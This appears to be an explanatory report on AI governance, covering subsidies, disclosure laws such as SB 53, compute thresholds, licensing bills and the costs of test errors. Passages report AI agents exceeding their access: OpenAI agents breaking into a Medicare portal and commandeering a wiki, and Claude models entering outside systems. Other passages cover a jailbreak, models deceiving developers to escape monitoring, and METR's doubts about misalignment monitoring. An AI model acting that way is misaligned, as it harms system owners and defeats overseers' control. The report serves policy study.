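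The model for the research credit is an American tax credit for drugs against rare diseases. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) says that the drug credit redirected money within rich drug companies and that regulators approved hundreds of such drugs in the following decades. The precedent is encouraging, but a drug regulator checks whether each drug works before anyone can sell it, and AI safety research has no comparable test. Arbel acknowledges that scores on many safety benchmarks rise just because models become more capable. He replies that companies already have every reason to invest in capabilities, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy would be irrational. But a company would not need an elaborate scheme to relabel work it was going to do anyway. In April 2026 Arbel was still presenting the research credit as a proposal.

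### Prizes and promised purchases

A prize pays for a result, and can reward work that rivals could copy for free, such as a better safety method. An *advance purchase commitment* is a promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, at an agreed price, if someone makes one that meets a specification. Either could pay for, for example, a tool that detects when an agent is hiding its actions from a monitor. But a developer could collect the money with a tool that catches the test cases and misses everything else. Keeping some test cases secret and paying part of the money after a year of real use would make that harder.

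Arbel cites the American programme that used federal purchasing to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. His proposal is looser than a purchase commitment. Companies that showed leadership on safety would get priority for federal contracts, faster security clearances and access to government data. He would also award a presidential medal, which he thinks is harder to game than a tax credit. His evidence is a workplace safety programme whose members have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages. Safer workplaces are more likely to apply and be admitted, though, so the figure doesn't show how much the programme improved them. These AI prizes and guarantees are also only proposals.

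### Investors and public buyers

Perhaps private investors and customers could put pressure on developers. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) proposes that developers publish standardised figures, such as how much computing they use each quarter for safety work, so that investors can steer money towards safer companies. The paper calculates that 1% of the assets held by large investment funds is about $330 billion.

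Their own formula shows the limit of this approach. They value an investment as

*E*(*X*) − *λσ*(*X*),

the expected return minus a penalty for its variability, where *λ* is how much the investor dislikes risk. *X* is the investor's private return, and Tomei and colleagues note that it leaves out harm to others unless someone deliberately adds it. Shareholders in the company from the safeguard example can lose their $10 billion, but the other $90 billion of damage is not in the formula. BP's shareholders did press for changes after the company's 2010 oil spill, which cost it $65 billion in clean-up and legal settlements, but BP was rich enough to pay. Developers could also improve their figures by counting more of their computing as safety work. Tomei and colleagues call this "safety washing" and hope that standard definitions will prevent it.

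Governments can also set conditions for the companies they buy from. The US Defense Department imposes cybersecurity requirements on its suppliers, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends requiring independent safety audits as a condition of buying AI. index.vn's *Americans for Responsible Innovation urges US to vet AI models* reports a plan to limit federal contracts to developers whose models pass government security reviews. Both proposals go well beyond the existing cybersecurity rules, and neither had become a general condition of federal contracts.

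A procurement condition rewards a company for passing the review, and the reward is limited to what the contract is worth. The company in the example needs another $150 million for the safeguard to be profitable, so it will comply if the government's business brings in more profit than that. Otherwise it can turn down the contract. It could also sell the government a carefully tested model while running a riskier one internally. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, do not focus on outside customers. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, see purchasing rules as one source of demand for independent checks, but argue that only a legal minimum applies to everyone.

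Government purchasing also needs scrutiny, because officials can often write conditions into contracts without a new statute. Arbel cites a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War as a sign of how much federal purchasing matters even to a leading developer. Officials could use the same leverage to make demands unrelated to safety.

### Sharing the gains with people at risk

Some proposals would give the public part of the profits from AI. A company can make a *windfall commitment*, a promise to give away profits above a very high level, or a government can take a stake in the company. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that, according to Osmonbekov, would give Americans part ownership of the companies through shares. The proposal was only a bill in 2026.

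Such schemes could answer the complaint that a few companies take the profits while everyone shares the danger, but a share of profits is poor compensation for an accident because it pays when things go well. If a $100 billion accident bankrupted the company, a half share in it would be worth nothing. To compensate people for bearing the risk, the company in the example would have to pay them $1 billion a year whether or not an accident happened. A half share would provide that only if yearly profits reached $2 billion.

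A company that promises to share its profits has still decided what risks other people will run without asking for their consent. A stake that an elected legislature votes for is better in this respect, at least for that country's voters. People in other countries would get neither a vote nor a share under the Sanders plan. A global tax, which Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* advocates, could in principle send them money, but it would not give them a say in what OpenAI trains. A government that owned half of a developer would also lose money whenever its own regulators delayed a model.

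## Duties to disclose risks and report incidents

Courts need records to decide whether a developer was careless, insurers need them to set premiums, and tax offices need them to determine what they are taxing. Developers hold most of these records, and disclosure laws require them to share some. Because these laws don't restrict what developers build or release, they are the mildest legal tool. California, New York, Illinois and the EU have all enacted such laws.

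### Four duties

A *safety framework* is a company's published account of which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A *risk report* describes the tests the company ran on particular models and the danger it thinks remains. An *incident report* tells an authority about something that has gone wrong. *Whistleblower protection* forbids companies to punish employees who raise concerns, so that managers are not the only source of the information these documents cover.

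| Duty | What outsiders learn | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | What the company promised | Compare the promise with its conduct, or cite it in court as evidence of reasonable care |
| Risk report | How dangerous the company thinks a model is, and why | Check the argument, or price the risk |
| Incident report | What happened | Warn possible victims and other developers |
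| Whistleblower protection | What the company left out | Work out which records to demand |

Competitors can use these documents too. In the example of the two companies and the costly test, each needed to know whether the other had tested. They could learn this from a published report, as long as companies can't safely lie in it.

### What SB 53 requires

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes the law's predecessor, SB 1047, as a stricter version that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

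SB 53 applies to *frontier developers*, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Most of the law's duties apply only to *large* developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. The framework must cover *catastrophic risk*, which the statute defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries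 out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model, and say how much outsiders were involved in them. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. It may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must describe what it removed and keep the full version for five years.

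All frontier developers must report a *critical safety incident* to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish or report, misleads the public about catastrophic risk, or violates its own framework. The penalty clause does not cover smaller developers, so there is little means of enforcing their duty to report incidents.

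### The Medicare breach under these rules

Counted from 12 August, when OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach, a 15-day limit would have expired two weeks before the company emailed Services Australia. But SB 53 would probably not have required a report at all. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers four things:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury
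- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer in order to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The agent in the Medicare portal injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI did not have to report the incident to California unless the agent had also deceived the company in the way the last item describes. The same seems to be true of the Hugging Face attack. Even a reportable incident would have gone to a California office that has no duty to tell the Australian government, and California's public records law does not cover these reports.

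The reporting deadline also runs only from the date a company discovers an incident, so a company that never looks for incidents will not miss it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems during hacking tests, because a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. The company found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, which dated from January, only in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It then screened about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

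Voluntary disclosure has been unreliable. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) discusses OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI apparently knew about this for many months before it became public.

A broader definition would have drawbacks, since an office that received every odd transcript would struggle to find the serious ones. A sensible rule might require any unauthorised access to someone else's computers to be reported to the owner as well as the state, whether or not it did damage. That would have covered both of OpenAI's 2026 break-ins and Anthropic's four, without anyone having to estimate the odds of a catastrophe. In November 2026 state officials recommended wider incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026),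 though the legislature would still have to act on the recommendation.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Amendments brought New York's RAISE Act close to SB 53, but it sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk |
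|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| Main threshold | 10<sup>26</sup> operations, plus $500 million in revenue for most duties | Much the same | Presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations; the European Commission can add other models |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
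| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Illinois also has such a law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, groups it with the other two as legislation based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The EU requires more than disclosure. A developer of a model with "systemic risk" must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains these duties in more detail and sets deadlines for reporting incidents, which range from two to 15 days depending on the harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The developer sends its framework and model report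 to the Commission's AI Office but need not publish them in full.

A developer with $20 billion in turnover could owe the EU $600 million in fines, 600 times California's maximum for one violation. Such a company might treat California's fine as a minor expense, though it would probably care more about a public finding that it had lied.

The American laws also face federal opposition. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws, among others.

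### Which models should count

All these laws rely on a count of training operations. For the main stage of training, a common approximation is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. A model with 500 billion weights trained on 33 trillion tokens takes about 10<sup>26</sup> operations, enough to reach California's line. One with 100 billion weights and 30 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which puts it under the European rules but not the Californian ones.

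The count is attractive because a developer can estimate it before training begins. Its weakness is that better methods achieve the same result with less computing. If the operations needed for a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, matching a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> two years later and 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> after three. The last figure is below both thresholds.

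Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that advanced the frontier. If the legal count agrees, those models are not frontier models under SB 53. Anthropic would not have to publish a transparency report when it released one, and an accident involving one would not be a critical safety incident, however bad it was. Anthropic publishes long reports anyway, but a less willing company could do only what the law requires.

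Kaplan adds that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. Outsiders therefore have to ask the company to find out which models the law covers, which is a poor basis for a law meant to make outsiders less dependent on what companies choose to say.

| Threshold | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training operations | Known before training | Efficient models escape it |
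| Capability | Closest to the danger | Someone has to test the model before knowing whether the rules apply |
| Spending on a model | Appears in accounts | Falling prices, and costs that companies can book elsewhere |
| Company size | Stable, and covers internal models | Revenue misses a well-funded developer with few customers |

California's SB 1047 would have covered AI models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost above $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10<sup>26</sup> threshold.

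A capability threshold needs a measure that companies can't easily manipulate. One candidate is *pretraining loss*, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. If the model gives probability *p<sub>i</sub>* to the *i*th of *n* tokens, the loss is

*L* = −(1/*n*) Σ ln *p<sub>i</sub>*,

and a lower loss means better prediction. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. It ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do. Companies would also have to measure it on the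 same text.

Disclosure duties should probably depend first on the size of the company. A sufficiently large developer, measured by research spending as well as revenue, would report on all its most capable models, including internal ones and those that took little computing to train. This would cover some harmless models, but an unnecessary report does far less harm than an unnecessary ban. The EU lets officials designate a model that falls below its numerical threshold, which is a useful backstop when a small developer builds an unexpectedly capable model.

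### Employees who raise concerns

Frameworks, risk reports and incident reports pass through management before outsiders read them. An employee may know that a test failed or that a manager decided not to investigate. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a violation of the law, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing about the concern.

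SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. Suppose a salesperson learns that an internal AI agent has been breaking into customers' systems and that executives have decided to keep quiet. SB 53 would not protect the salesperson, whose job does not include handling such risks. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports illegal conduct, but if nobody was hurt, the executives' silence may be legal because SB 53 defines incidents narrowly.

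Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower rules have covered people who report breaches of the AI Act. They protect contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, but only for reporting breaches of the law, not dangers in general.

### "Trust but verify" after a year

The Carnegie report that Ziosi co-wrote defends trusting companies while checking their claims, mainly because this helps gather evidence for later laws. AEI likewise calls mandatory transparency the right start for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

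Ziosi and coauthors say that in the year since SB 53 passed, hypothetical risks became documented ones, as models exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases. The law also inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. But the coauthors conclude that California still needs better capacity to evaluate models, fuller information about serious incidents, and a way to address AI that fully automates AI research. One of them has since moved to Anthropic, and another to the California office that receives the incident reports.

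SB 53 probably didn't produce the year's most useful evidence. Hugging Face alerted OpenAI to the attack on its platform, and OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed other break-ins themselves. Companies may have filed other reports confidentially, but the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish even an anonymised summary before 2027. The first year shows that the dangers are real and that other states will copy the law's approach, but it doesn't yet show that compulsory disclosure reveals dangers companies would have hidden or makes companies more careful.

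The case for learning first also depends on having time to learn. As Moses points out, a California bill usually takes effect the January after it passes unless two-thirds of legislators agree to an earlier date. A rule prompted by an incident in October might not take effect until more than a year later, and by then developers would have released several new models.

### What METR could learn from a risk report

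The fullest test of disclosure so far is Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026). *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that the company raised its estimate of the danger from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic argued that its models probably could not do much in secret, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its monitoring would probably limit the harm.

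Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions.

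Their doubt about detection matters more than it may seem to. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and that a safe model gets a reassuring report 95% of the time. If a dangerous model would also get one 60% of the time, then after a reassuring report the chance of danger is

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 6.6%.

If a dangerous model would get a reassuring report only 5% of the time, such a report lowers the chance that the model is dangerous to about 0.6%. A report based on weaker tests could read identically, so readers need someone who can judge the tests to tell them how much the report should reassure them.

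An argument that AI models are safe because their capabilities are limited may be sound for the models of July 2026, but it does not show that their successors will be safe, since developers are working hard to remove those limits.

Jurkovic and colleagues also changed their assessment after seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would probably have trusted the monitoring too much. METR had much greater access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a real safety concern in a race, but also a commercial one, and outsiders can't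 tell how much each contributed.

### The objection that companies grade themselves

Under SB 53, a company chooses its own tests, interprets the results and decides how much risk to accept. None of the theories of legitimacy gives a private firm a mandate to decide how much risk everyone else should accept. Defenders of disclosure reply that it creates a record others can use to hold the company accountable.

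There is decent evidence for this reply. In its review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR said it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence from other sources. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Preparing records for METR also led Anthropic to discover its fourth hacking incident. California is suing OpenAI partly over what the company told the public about its safeguards, and the state would have had less basis for its suit if OpenAI had said nothing.

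A company that can be punished for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, complained that Anthropic wrote a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, with no binding provisions on internal use. Dario Amodei defends the document as necessary for flexibility. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company manages risks from internal use, but the description need not include any commitment that the company could be caught breaking.

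More detailed rules about content would reduce vagueness, as would much larger penalties for hiding an incident than for missing an ambitious target, but neither would settle what counts as safe enough. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by July, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was still low. Anthropic had set that threshold and could revise it. SB 53 gives California no power to demand a safer framework from a company whose framework is honest and which follows it.

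## Government permission to train or release a model

Under SB 53, a developer may release any model as long as it tells the truth about the model and follows its own framework. A stricter law would make the developer wait for someone else's approval. People call many such rules "licensing", but the rules differ a lot in what a company must do and in what happens if officials don't act.

| | What the company must do | If the government does nothing | Who must prove its case |
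|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Put itself or its model on an official list | The company goes ahead | Nobody has to prove anything about danger |
| Notification | Announce a training run or release in advance, and perhaps wait | The company goes ahead when the wait ends | The government, if it wants to object |
| Company licence | Show that it is competent and secure before it starts | A newcomer can't start, but a licensed company carries on | The company to get the licence, the government to take it away |
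| Model approval | Show that each model is safe enough | The model stays unreleased | The company |
| Emergency halt | Shut a model down when ordered to | The model keeps running | The government |

The burden of proof, shown in the last column, can decide whether a model is released. Suppose the best available tests leave a 5% chance that a model is dangerous. The developer can't release it if the developer has to show that the chance is below 1%, but can if the government has to show that the chance is above 50%. Tests of frontier models are rarely conclusive, so whoever carries the burden of proof will often lose.

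A company licence can cover security, staff and the handling of accidents, all of which outlast any one model, and it applies even to work the company never releases. But a well-run company can still train a dangerous model. Model approval covers the model itself, but has to be repeated for each new version. A bill can also combine these forms of permission. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, once drafted one that sorted models into tiers. As Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *RTFB*, a model reached the middle tier at 10<sup>24</sup> training operations, a threshold he thought too low. It reached the next tier if it had a capability that could pose major security risks, or was at or near the frontier.

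Some people would regulate uses of AI, such as hiring or medicine, and leave models alone. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that supporters of this approach want developers to be free to experiment, while supporters of rules for models would rather burden a few developers and leave everyone else free to use the technology. It adds that rules for uses can be as onerous as rules for models, and often more so. A more basic weakness of rules for uses is that they can miss accidents like those of 2026, when no customer was using the agent that broke into the Medicare portal.

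### What governments already do

No American federal statute required permission to release a frontier model in early December 2026. There was a voluntary procedure, which President Trump set up on 2 June in Executive Order 14409. The text, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives officials 60 days to arrange the following:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and codes, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered".
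2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on counts.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The order states that nothing in this procedure authorises a mandatory licence. The 30 days were a compromise. The Washington lobbying firm BGR (2026) reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. The threshold concerns only hacking, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

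According to a letter from the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The department invoked a rarely used power and cited a national security concern that it did not disclose. Officials later described the concern as a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The order took effect immediately, and because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, it had to switch both models off for everyone.

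That may not have been an isolated case. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the administration as "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". This is compatible with the executive order, which creates no new licence but leaves agencies' existing powers untouched. American developers therefore face something close to an approval requirement that no statute defines. This resembles the hypothetical agency with secret criteria, except that no legislature designed it for this purpose.

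China comes closer to approval by law. Under its interim measures of 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI service that could sway opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice the regulator reviews the service and can keep it off the market, so filing is more than notification. The standard comes from the tests that Hadfield and Clark describe, which mostly concern what a chatbot will say and count how often it refuses forbidden questions. The measures also leave out systems that a company doesn't offer to the public, so an internal agent like OpenAI's would not have needed permission in China either.

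### Three bills in Congress

Three American proposals would write government permission into law. Hashim and colleagues find that all three have much the same structure, with a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a programme of tests, and a government power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft, and Representative Lori Trahan had revised her FRONTIER Act, which dates from July.

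| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations, which are private bodies with a government licence | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent verification organisations |
| Before release | The developer needs approval | The model must meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it | No binding federal standards, but the government can block a model |
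| Who must prove its case | The developer | The developer on the standards, the government for a block | Mainly the government |
| Limits on the pace of development | No | Yes | No |

MONITOR has the purest approval requirement. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest bill overall because its evaluators would test models before the company used them internally as well as before release. One of its sponsors, the Republican Celeste Maloy, said that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework", which puts the initial burden on them. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, also describes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". These would supplement SAFE's liability clause.

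FRONTIER relies more on information than on permission. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July version, calls it "a visibility bill at heart" with an emergency power. That version applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including later modifications, according to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Kaplan says most of the Claude models of 2026 took less computing than that to train, so the revised bill could miss them if it keeps the same threshold.

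Other proposals use only some of these tools. A bill from Representative Ted Lieu and others would require companies to build a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that combined a power to block models with a legal duty of care, but would have overridden state AI laws.

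### What Anthropic asked for

In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains why it would be hard to block a model under the bill. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case that the model was dangerous. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft never mentions the harm of leaving the model on the market.

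The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI and stopped state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It would never have allowed the Commerce Department to set standards for what counts as safe. Hashim concludes that the draft might have made it harder to block a dangerous model than it already was, though he praises its provisions on security, models that escape containment and automated research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

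The June order shows why Anthropic wanted a judge involved. A company that loses two products overnight, for reasons the government won't disclose, can fairly complain about the process. But a full trial is a poor way to handle a model that may be hacking hospitals. A law could let officials halt a model for, say, two weeks if they give written reasons, privately to a judge if necessary, and require a court's approval for a longer halt. That would give the developer a hearing without leaving the model running in the meantime.

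Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, outlines a tougher approach that includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. Amodei also wants companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause.

### A test that is right nine times in ten

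All these schemes depend on tests, and tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose companies submit 1,000 models, of which 20 are dangerous, and the agency's test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones.

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Released | 2 | 882 | 884 |

The test works as intended, reducing the share of dangerous models among those released from 2% to about 0.2%. However, about five out of six of the models it blocks are safe, which would bring bad publicity.

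Whether that is worth it depends on the cost of each error. Let *H* be the expected harm from releasing a dangerous model and *D* the cost of blocking a safe one. Screening is better than releasing everything if 18*H* > 98*D*, so *H* must be at least 5.4 times *D*. For any share *p* of dangerous models, detection rate *s* and false alarm rate *f*, the condition is

*psH* > (1 − *p*)*fD*.

Blocking every model would prevent another two dangerous releases but also block another 882 safe models, so it makes sense only if *H* is more than 441 times *D*.

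Suppose a dangerous model has a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion accident, so *H* is $1 billion and the test prevents $18 billion of expected harm. If each false alarm delays a useful model by a few months, costing $50 million, the false alarms cost $4.9 billion in total and the test is worth using. If each one permanently denies the public a useful model worth $500 million, they cost $49 billion, and society would be better off without the test.

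Testing flagged models a second time can make the scheme worthwhile. If the second test is as accurate as the first and its errors are unrelated, about 16 dangerous models and 10 safe ones stay blocked. Even if each safe model blocked permanently costs $500 million and each one delayed costs $50 million, the benefits exceed the costs by almost $7 billion. But a second test with the same weaknesses as the first will mostly repeat its errors.

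The detection rate is the least certain number, given METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods. If a test caught only 40% of dangerous models, *H* would have to be more than 12 times *D*, and 12 of the 20 would still pass and receive an official approval that might reassure their users.

Real agencies would also see far fewer models. With 20 submissions a year and the same rates, an agency would block about two safe models a year and a dangerous one about every three years. It would be hard to tell which of the blocked models were dangerous, since a blocked model can't cause an accident. The agency's record would therefore provide little evidence about its accuracy.

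### Can officials recognise the danger in time?

The break-ins by OpenAI's models during training and testing support the idea that some dangers appear before release. But the jailbreak that led to the June order became known only after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were in use. Millions of users try things that testers never thought of, and companies connect models to new tools. Guha and colleagues list a related difficulty with licensing, which is that standards for a model are hard to define without knowing what people will use it for. A government that requires approval therefore also needs an emergency power to act after release.

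It is less clear that an agency could judge what it saw. In comments on a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that no agreed methods exist for measuring loss of control, *recursive self-improvement* (AI systems building better AI systems), or even how much a model would help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Under the framework, the Commerce Department's testing centre would have developed the methods later, together with the companies it was supposed to measure. The institute warns that definitions can take years, citing a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after Congress passed it, officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report.

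The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in favour of private verifiers, also says that the tests "don't exist yet". Both sources are right about hidden misalignment, but they slightly overstate the problem for hacking. The government has hacking experts at the NSA, and a test can show clearly whether a model gets into the target computer. A sensible law might start by requiring approval for hacking ability and rely on disclosure for dangers that nobody can yet measure.

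A lack of accepted safety tests causes opposite problems depending on who has the burden of proof. If a developer must prove that its model won't escape control, and no accepted test can show this, the approval requirement becomes a ban. If the model can go ahead unless officials object by a deadline, an understaffed agency will let it through unexamined. Either outcome could happen without lawmakers intending it, so they should choose between them deliberately.

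### What a month's delay costs

Suppose a model brings society $5 billion of benefits over a year, after which a better one replaces it. Each day of delay deprives society of about $14 million. Suppose also that the developer has skipped the $200 million safeguard from the earlier examples, which would halve the chance of a $100 billion accident. A review is certain to discover this and make the company buy the safeguard.

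| Chance of an accident without the safeguard | Net gain from the safeguard | Longest review worth having |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $300 million | 22 days |
| 2% | $800 million | 58 days |
| 4% | $1,800 million | 131 days |

On these numbers, the 14-day wait that some in the industry wanted would be worthwhile in every row. The 30-day wait in the executive order would be worthwhile only if the chance is at least 2%, and the 90-day wait in the May draft only at 4%. The justified wait is shorter if the review might miss the problem or if the developer would have bought the safeguard anyway.

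The table probably overstates the losses from waiting. Officials can work alongside the company's own testers, so a 30-day review doesn't have to delay release by 30 days. Some of the time is also useful because, under the executive order, trusted partners can use a powerful hacking model to find and close holes in their systems before criminals get anything similar. However, a delay may help a foreign rival that faces no review, and that effect is much harder to quantify.

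### Models already at work inside the company

MONITOR requires approval before release, and the executive order's 30 days are counted back from the first release to trusted partners, so both would have missed the agent in the Medicare portal. Internal use also matters because a company can use an unreleased model to build its successor. By the time officials examine one model, a more dangerous one may already exist.

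Under SAFE, evaluators would test a model before internal deployment, and the Commerce Department's testing centre could order companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what goes into building the models. The centre could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

Limits on training inputs and limits on capabilities are both hard to apply. Inputs such as computing power are easy to measure, but a limit on them becomes less effective as training methods improve. If a company may double its computing power each year, and new methods cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds in the same year, its effective computing power grows sixfold. A limit on capabilities addresses the danger more directly, but a company might learn that it had broken the limit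 only after training the model. Testing unfinished versions during training would give earlier warning, and it would be easier with evaluators already on site.

A waiting period like Amodei's avoids measuring growth directly, though someone must still decide which models are "much stronger". It also slows a company most when the danger is greatest. Suppose a new model makes research *k* times faster, and the company must work without it for the first *w* days. If the project would otherwise have lasted longer than that at the old speed, the wait delays the next model by

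*w*(1 − 1/*k*) days.

A 90-day wait delays research by 45 days if the model doubles the speed of research, and by 81 days if it makes research ten times faster. Outsiders get 90 days to examine the model in both cases.

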